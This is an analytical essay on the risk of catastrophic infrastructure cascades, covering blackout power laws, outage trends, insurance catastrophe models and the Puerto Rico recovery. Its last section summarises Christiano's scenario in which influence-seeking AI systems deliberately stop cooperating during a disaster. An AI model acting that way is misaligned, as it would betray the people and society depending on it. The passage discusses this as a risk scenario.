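Clauset and his co-authors estimated the exponent of 2.3 from only about 59 blackouts, with an uncertainty of 0.3. A blackout ten times as large could therefore be 10 to 40 times rarer. Their tests also could not rule out a log-normal distribution, whose tail eventually falls faster, or even an exponential one. They called the support for a power law "moderate". *Self-Organized Criticality in Solar and Stellar Flares* (2019), which reanalysed the same kind of data, found a good fit but noted that there were too few blackouts to reveal small departures from a power law.

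The estimated rarity of large blackouts also depends on where the tail is taken to start. Carreras and colleagues used more years of data and started the tail at 90,000 customers. Their result implies that a blackout ten times as large is only about seven times rarer. In Europe, the power law described at most 17% of the events in *Analysis of major failures in Europe's power grid* (2009), so it is of little use for describing ordinary failures.

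The evidence that blackout sizes have a heavy tail is stronger than the evidence for any single exponent. *Revisiting and modeling power-law distributions in empirical outage data of power systems* (2023) lists density exponents between 1.6 and 2.1 for New Zealand, China, Norway, Sweden and Europe as a whole, with blackout size measured by lost power or energy. Independent records from different grids would be unlikely to agree this well if large blackouts were as rare as a thin tail implies.

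No blackout can be larger than the grid it occurs in. Carreras and colleagues put the limit for the western grid at about 150,000 MW, five times the largest blackout in their data. Because of this limit, the true variance of blackout size is finite, though still very large. When they added one hypothetical blackout of the whole grid to the records, the estimated risk from large blackouts rose by a factor of two to five. Nobody knows whether the power law continues that far, and in some cascade models the very largest blackouts are much rarer than they would be under a power law.

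*Quantifying resilience for distribution system customers with SALEDI* (2026) argues for extending the trend anyway, because the largest possible blackout has probably not happened yet. Extending it is sensible when deciding how much emergency equipment to buy, since ignoring blackouts larger than any on record would assume they cannot happen. But the extended trend is a poor basis for stating how often a total blackout will occur.

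Connecting power grids raises the limit on how large a cascade can become. In July 2012, a blackout spread across three connected regional grids in India, covering an area where more than 600 million people lived. Operators restored most of the power within about a day.

### Why large blackouts are so common

One explanation is self-organised criticality, in which a system's ordinary behaviour keeps it close to the point where small disturbances can grow. The standard example is a pile of sand. Adding grains steepens the slope until some slide, which makes the slope gentler again. The pile therefore stays near its critical slope and produces avalanches of every size.

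Carreras, Newman and colleagues (2004), in *Evidence for Self-Organized Criticality in a Time Series*, suggest that power grids behave like sandpiles. Demand grows by about 2% a year and pushes equipment closer to its limits. After a blackout, engineers strengthen the parts that failed, but growing demand gradually uses up the improvement. Carreras and colleagues compared 427 North American blackouts with avalanches in a simulated sandpile and found very similar distributions. Leaving out the half of the blackouts that utilities blamed on weather made almost no difference.

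Different causes can produce similar distributions, and the 2004 study presents its explanation only as a possibility. It found long-term correlations between blackouts, as the explanation predicts, but the later study found only weak signs of them in the western grid. A grid close to its critical point would have a λ near 1. The average for historical line outages is 0.28, although λ can rise late in a large cascade.

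In *Blackouts, risk, and fat-tailed distributions*, Weron and Simonsen questioned the theory, partly because of the times between blackouts. Carreras and his co-authors replied in 2016 that these times depend on what triggers blackouts, such as storms, and not on whether the grid is near a critical point. This answers one objection to the theory but is not evidence for it.

Nesti, Sloothaak and Zwart (2020), in *Emergence of scale-free blackout sizes in power grids*, propose a simpler explanation, that blackout sizes follow a power law because city sizes do. When failures split a grid into sections, a section that contains a very large city may not generate enough power to supply it, and the shortage is roughly proportional to the city's size. The power-law exponents are close, at 2.37 for US cities and 2.3 for blackouts. In their simulations of the German grid, at least 90% of blackouts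 involved only one such split.

The uncertainty of 0.3 in the blackout exponent makes the match less convincing. The German simulation also did not reproduce a power law, which Nesti and colleagues attribute to the small number of nodes. The Iberian blackout fits their account poorly too, because many generators disconnected in sequence before the peninsula separated from France. A third explanation is highly optimised tolerance, in which designers protect a system against expected shocks but leave it exposed to others.

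The theories lead to different advice. If demand growth uses up every improvement, engineers have to keep adding capacity. If city sizes determine the tail, a stronger network makes large blackouts somewhat rarer but does not change how their frequency falls with size. Nesti and his co-authors therefore recommend local generators and batteries that help customers get through a blackout. These are useful under either theory, because stronger lines would not eliminate large blackouts in either case. The 2016 study also reports that some measures against small blackouts can eventually make large ones more likely.

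### Whether outages are growing

Uptime Institute's *Uptime Announces Annual Outage Analysis Report 2026* (2026), based on surveys and public reports, finds that data centre outages per site have fallen for five years in a row, although the decline has slowed recently. But ServerNews' *Uptime Institute*, a Russian article about the same research, reports that the share of public incidents lasting more than 48 hours has risen for two years in a row. Many of these longer incidents involved damaged optical fibre outside the data centre.

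DCD's *Number of data center fires and power failures has doubled since 2024* is compatible with the improvement if the two findings count different things. For example, if the number of data centres rose by 50% while outages per site fell by 10%, total outages would rise by 35%. An incident register may also grow because more people report to it.

User reports are also mixed. Downdetector received nearly 6 million reports of problems in the United States in the seven days to 16 November 2026, its highest weekly total in a year, according to Walker. But it counted only three major outages in the 30 days before her article, compared with a typical five. One outage of a popular service can produce a record week even when outages are less frequent than usual. The totals also depend on how many people notice a failure, and far more would notice an email outage than a failed radar feed.

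*The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026) attributes the year's major incidents mainly to software bugs, hardware limits and cooling problems. One exception was a series of drone strikes in March on AWS data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, which forced customers to move their workloads to other data centres. Separate availability zones may not protect against such an attack, because it can damage several sites at once.

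These sources give no good evidence that outages are becoming more frequent. The rise in very long outages is more worrying, but two years of data are too few to establish a trend, because even ten-year averages for blackouts are unreliable.

### How insurers estimate large losses

Past claims are a poor guide to an outage that hits thousands of insured firms at once, because few such outages have happened. Insurers therefore use catastrophe models, which they first developed for hurricanes and earthquakes. For a cloud failure, modellers typically take four steps:

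1. They list the insured firms and estimate which cloud providers each one needs.
2. They generate thousands of possible outages, each with a probability, a duration and a set of failed services.
3. They calculate how much each firm would lose in each outage.
4. They apply the terms of each insurance policy and add up the payments.

Suppose a firm sells $1 million of goods a day, 40% of its sales depend on one provider, and it can recover a quarter of any missed sales later. It loses $300,000 per day of outage, or $12,500 an hour. An outage of 14.5 hours, the length of the AWS failure in October 2025, would cost it about $181,000. If its policy has a 12-hour waiting period before coverage begins, the insurer pays about $31,000. With an 8-hour waiting period, it pays about $81,000. The shorter waiting period multiplies the insured loss by 2.6 without changing the economic loss.

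In *Counting the Cost* (2017), the insurance market Lloyd's and the modelling firm Cyence imagined an attack on a hypervisor, the software that lets many customers share one physical server. The attackers alter the hypervisor so that many customers' servers fail. In the extreme version, the estimated economic loss averaged $53 billion, with a range of $15 billion to $121 billion. Insurance would have covered only about $8 billion.

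A year later, *Cloud Down*, by Lloyd's and the modelling firm AIR Worldwide, put US losses at up to about $15 billion if one leading provider failed for three to six days. Modellers have to guess which firms depend on a provider indirectly and how quickly customers could switch to an alternative. Both remain uncertain even after an event. CyberCube, another cyber-risk modelling firm, estimated that the AWS outage would cost insurers between $38 million and $581 million.

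The largest estimates cover whole economies over several years. In 2023, Lloyd's and the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies estimated that an attack on a major payments system could cost the world $3.5 trillion over five years, less than 1% of global economic output in that time. Such a model cannot show whether civilisation would survive a worse event, because it assumes that most of the economy keeps working and eventually recovers.

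### Whether a cascade could reach civilisation scale

Some writers on AI and existential risk argue that a cascade could leave most of the world unable to provide food, water and other essentials for years. For this to happen, the failure would have to spread across sectors, outlast stocks of essential goods, prevent repairs, and leave no region able to help.

There is good evidence that failures cross sectors within one region. During the Texas storm, gas and electricity shortages worsened each other, and the attack on Change Healthcare stopped payments to hospitals. Evidence for a worldwide physical cascade is much weaker, since no single power grid spans the world. Shared software can spread failures between continents, but even CrowdStrike's faulty update reached less than 1% of Windows computers. A global failure would therefore probably need a common cause, such as a defect in software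 that almost everyone uses.

How long people could wait depends on what runs out first. These are rough figures:

| Stock | How long it might last |
|---|---|
| Water in a town's storage tanks | About a day |
| Supplies at US hospitals, which plan for emergencies | About four days |
| Oil reserves that members of the International Energy Agency must hold | 90 days of net imports |
| World stocks of cereals | More than three months of normal use |

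The stocks that would run out soonest are held locally, while those that would last longer are often far from the people who need them. A country could have months of grain and its people could still go hungry if it lacked the fuel, payments and communications to distribute it. Most of the outages described earlier ended within hours or days, so they would have exhausted only the stocks that run out soonest. The distinction also matters for prevention, because a generator at a waterworks may save more lives in the first week than another month of grain.

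The third condition is that the failure disables repair. Circular dependencies slowed repairs at Facebook and Rogers, but engineers still finished within a day or so. Most cascades leave the equipment intact. The same relays that spread the Iberian blackout also protected generators from damage, which is one reason Spain could restore its grid in less than 16 hours. Destroyed equipment is harder to restore, because a large replacement transformer can take years to arrive. A cascade that destroyed equipment in many countries would be far more dangerous than one that only switched it off.

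Outside help was important in several recoveries, including Spain's and Maersk's. Even Portugal, which began its black start alone, recovered faster once it was connected to Spain. If every region failed together, each would have to rely on its own stocks, skills and working equipment.

The probability that all four conditions occur depends heavily on how closely they are linked. A long power cut, for example, could both empty stocks and obstruct repair. Suppose each condition has a 10% chance, given that the previous ones have occurred. The chance of all four is then 1 in 10,000. If the first still has a 10% chance but each later one has a 50% chance given the previous ones, the chance of all four is 1 in 80. These numbers are invented to illustrate why listing several obstacles is not enough to prove that a disaster is very unlikely.

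### Puerto Rico after Hurricane Maria

Puerto Rico came close to meeting the first three conditions on a smaller scale. Hurricane Maria struck on 20 September 2017 and cut off power to the whole island, home to about 3.3 million people. About 95% of mobile phone sites stopped working. Water pumps and hospitals lost mains electricity, and blocked roads made it hard to deliver fuel for generators. The storm itself caused much of the damage, so this was partly a common-cause failure and partly a cascade.

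In *Mortality in Puerto Rico after Hurricane Maria*, Kishore and colleagues (2018) found that the households they surveyed went an average of 84 days without electricity, 68 without water and 41 without mobile phone coverage between the hurricane and the end of 2017. Respondents attributed about a third of the deaths after the storm to delayed or interrupted medical care. A separate study by George Washington University estimated 2,975 excess deaths by February 2018. The utility did not restore power to almost all customers until August 2018, nearly 11 months after the storm.

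Throughout the recovery from Hurricane Maria, ships and aircraft brought food, water, generators and repair crews to Puerto Rico from the mainland, but the help was slow. The response to Hurricane Irma two weeks earlier had largely emptied the federal emergency warehouse on the island. The Puerto Rican utility, which was already bankrupt, waited more than a month before asking mainland utilities for aid. The disruption also reached the mainland, where hospitals ran short of intravenous fluid bags because factories on the island were damaged.

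Puerto Rico is evidence that a modern society can live through months without a working grid if it receives supplies from outside. It does not show how the island would have managed alone. Because the island imported most of its food, the death toll without outside help could have been far higher. A larger country with its own farms, fuel and factories might do better alone, but it would also have more people to support.

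### Two arguments about automation and fragility

*What failure looks like* (2019), by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, describes one way that AI systems could fail so badly that people could not recover. In this scenario, society gradually gives AI systems so much work that it can no longer manage without them. A war, natural disaster or cyberattack then puts some of these systems in conditions unlike those they trained on, and they start to fail. Their failures disrupt the conditions around other systems, which fail too. Some of the systems also seek influence, and deliberately stop cooperating when they would gain from the disaster.

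Past recoveries are evidence against this happening soon. Maersk's staff could do much of the work by hand, and engineers at AT&T, Microsoft and AWS could still understand and repair their systems. But Christiano's argument concerns a future in which people have lost these abilities, so past recoveries cannot refute it. A warning sign would be that companies can no longer run essential services by hand, even during a planned exercise, because past recoveries would then be much less reassuring.

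Christiano also worries that preventing small failures could remove the warnings that would persuade people to act before a large one. Medium-sized failures have so far provided plenty of these warnings about ordinary automation, but far fewer about groups of AI agents, which operators have only recently begun to use in infrastructure.

David Manheim's *The Fragile World Hypothesis* (2020) makes a broader argument that does not require AI to seek influence. It suggests that technological progress may make societies more complex and interdependent until they become fragile, and that this may be hard to avoid. People gain from specialisation and efficiency in the short term, much as Rasmussen's managers gain from cutting costs, while the danger builds up across the system.

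Manheim's hypothesis is compatible with falling outage rates, because a fragile system might fail rarely but very badly. This also makes the hypothesis hard to test, since robust and fragile systems could both have long calm periods. Recovery times would be a better test than the number of failures. If fragility is increasing, outages of similar initial size should take longer to repair, spread to more sectors and require more outside help. The recent rise in data-centre incidents lasting over 48 hours fits the first prediction, but it does not measure spread across sectors or the need for outside help, and much of the rise involved ordinary fibre damage.
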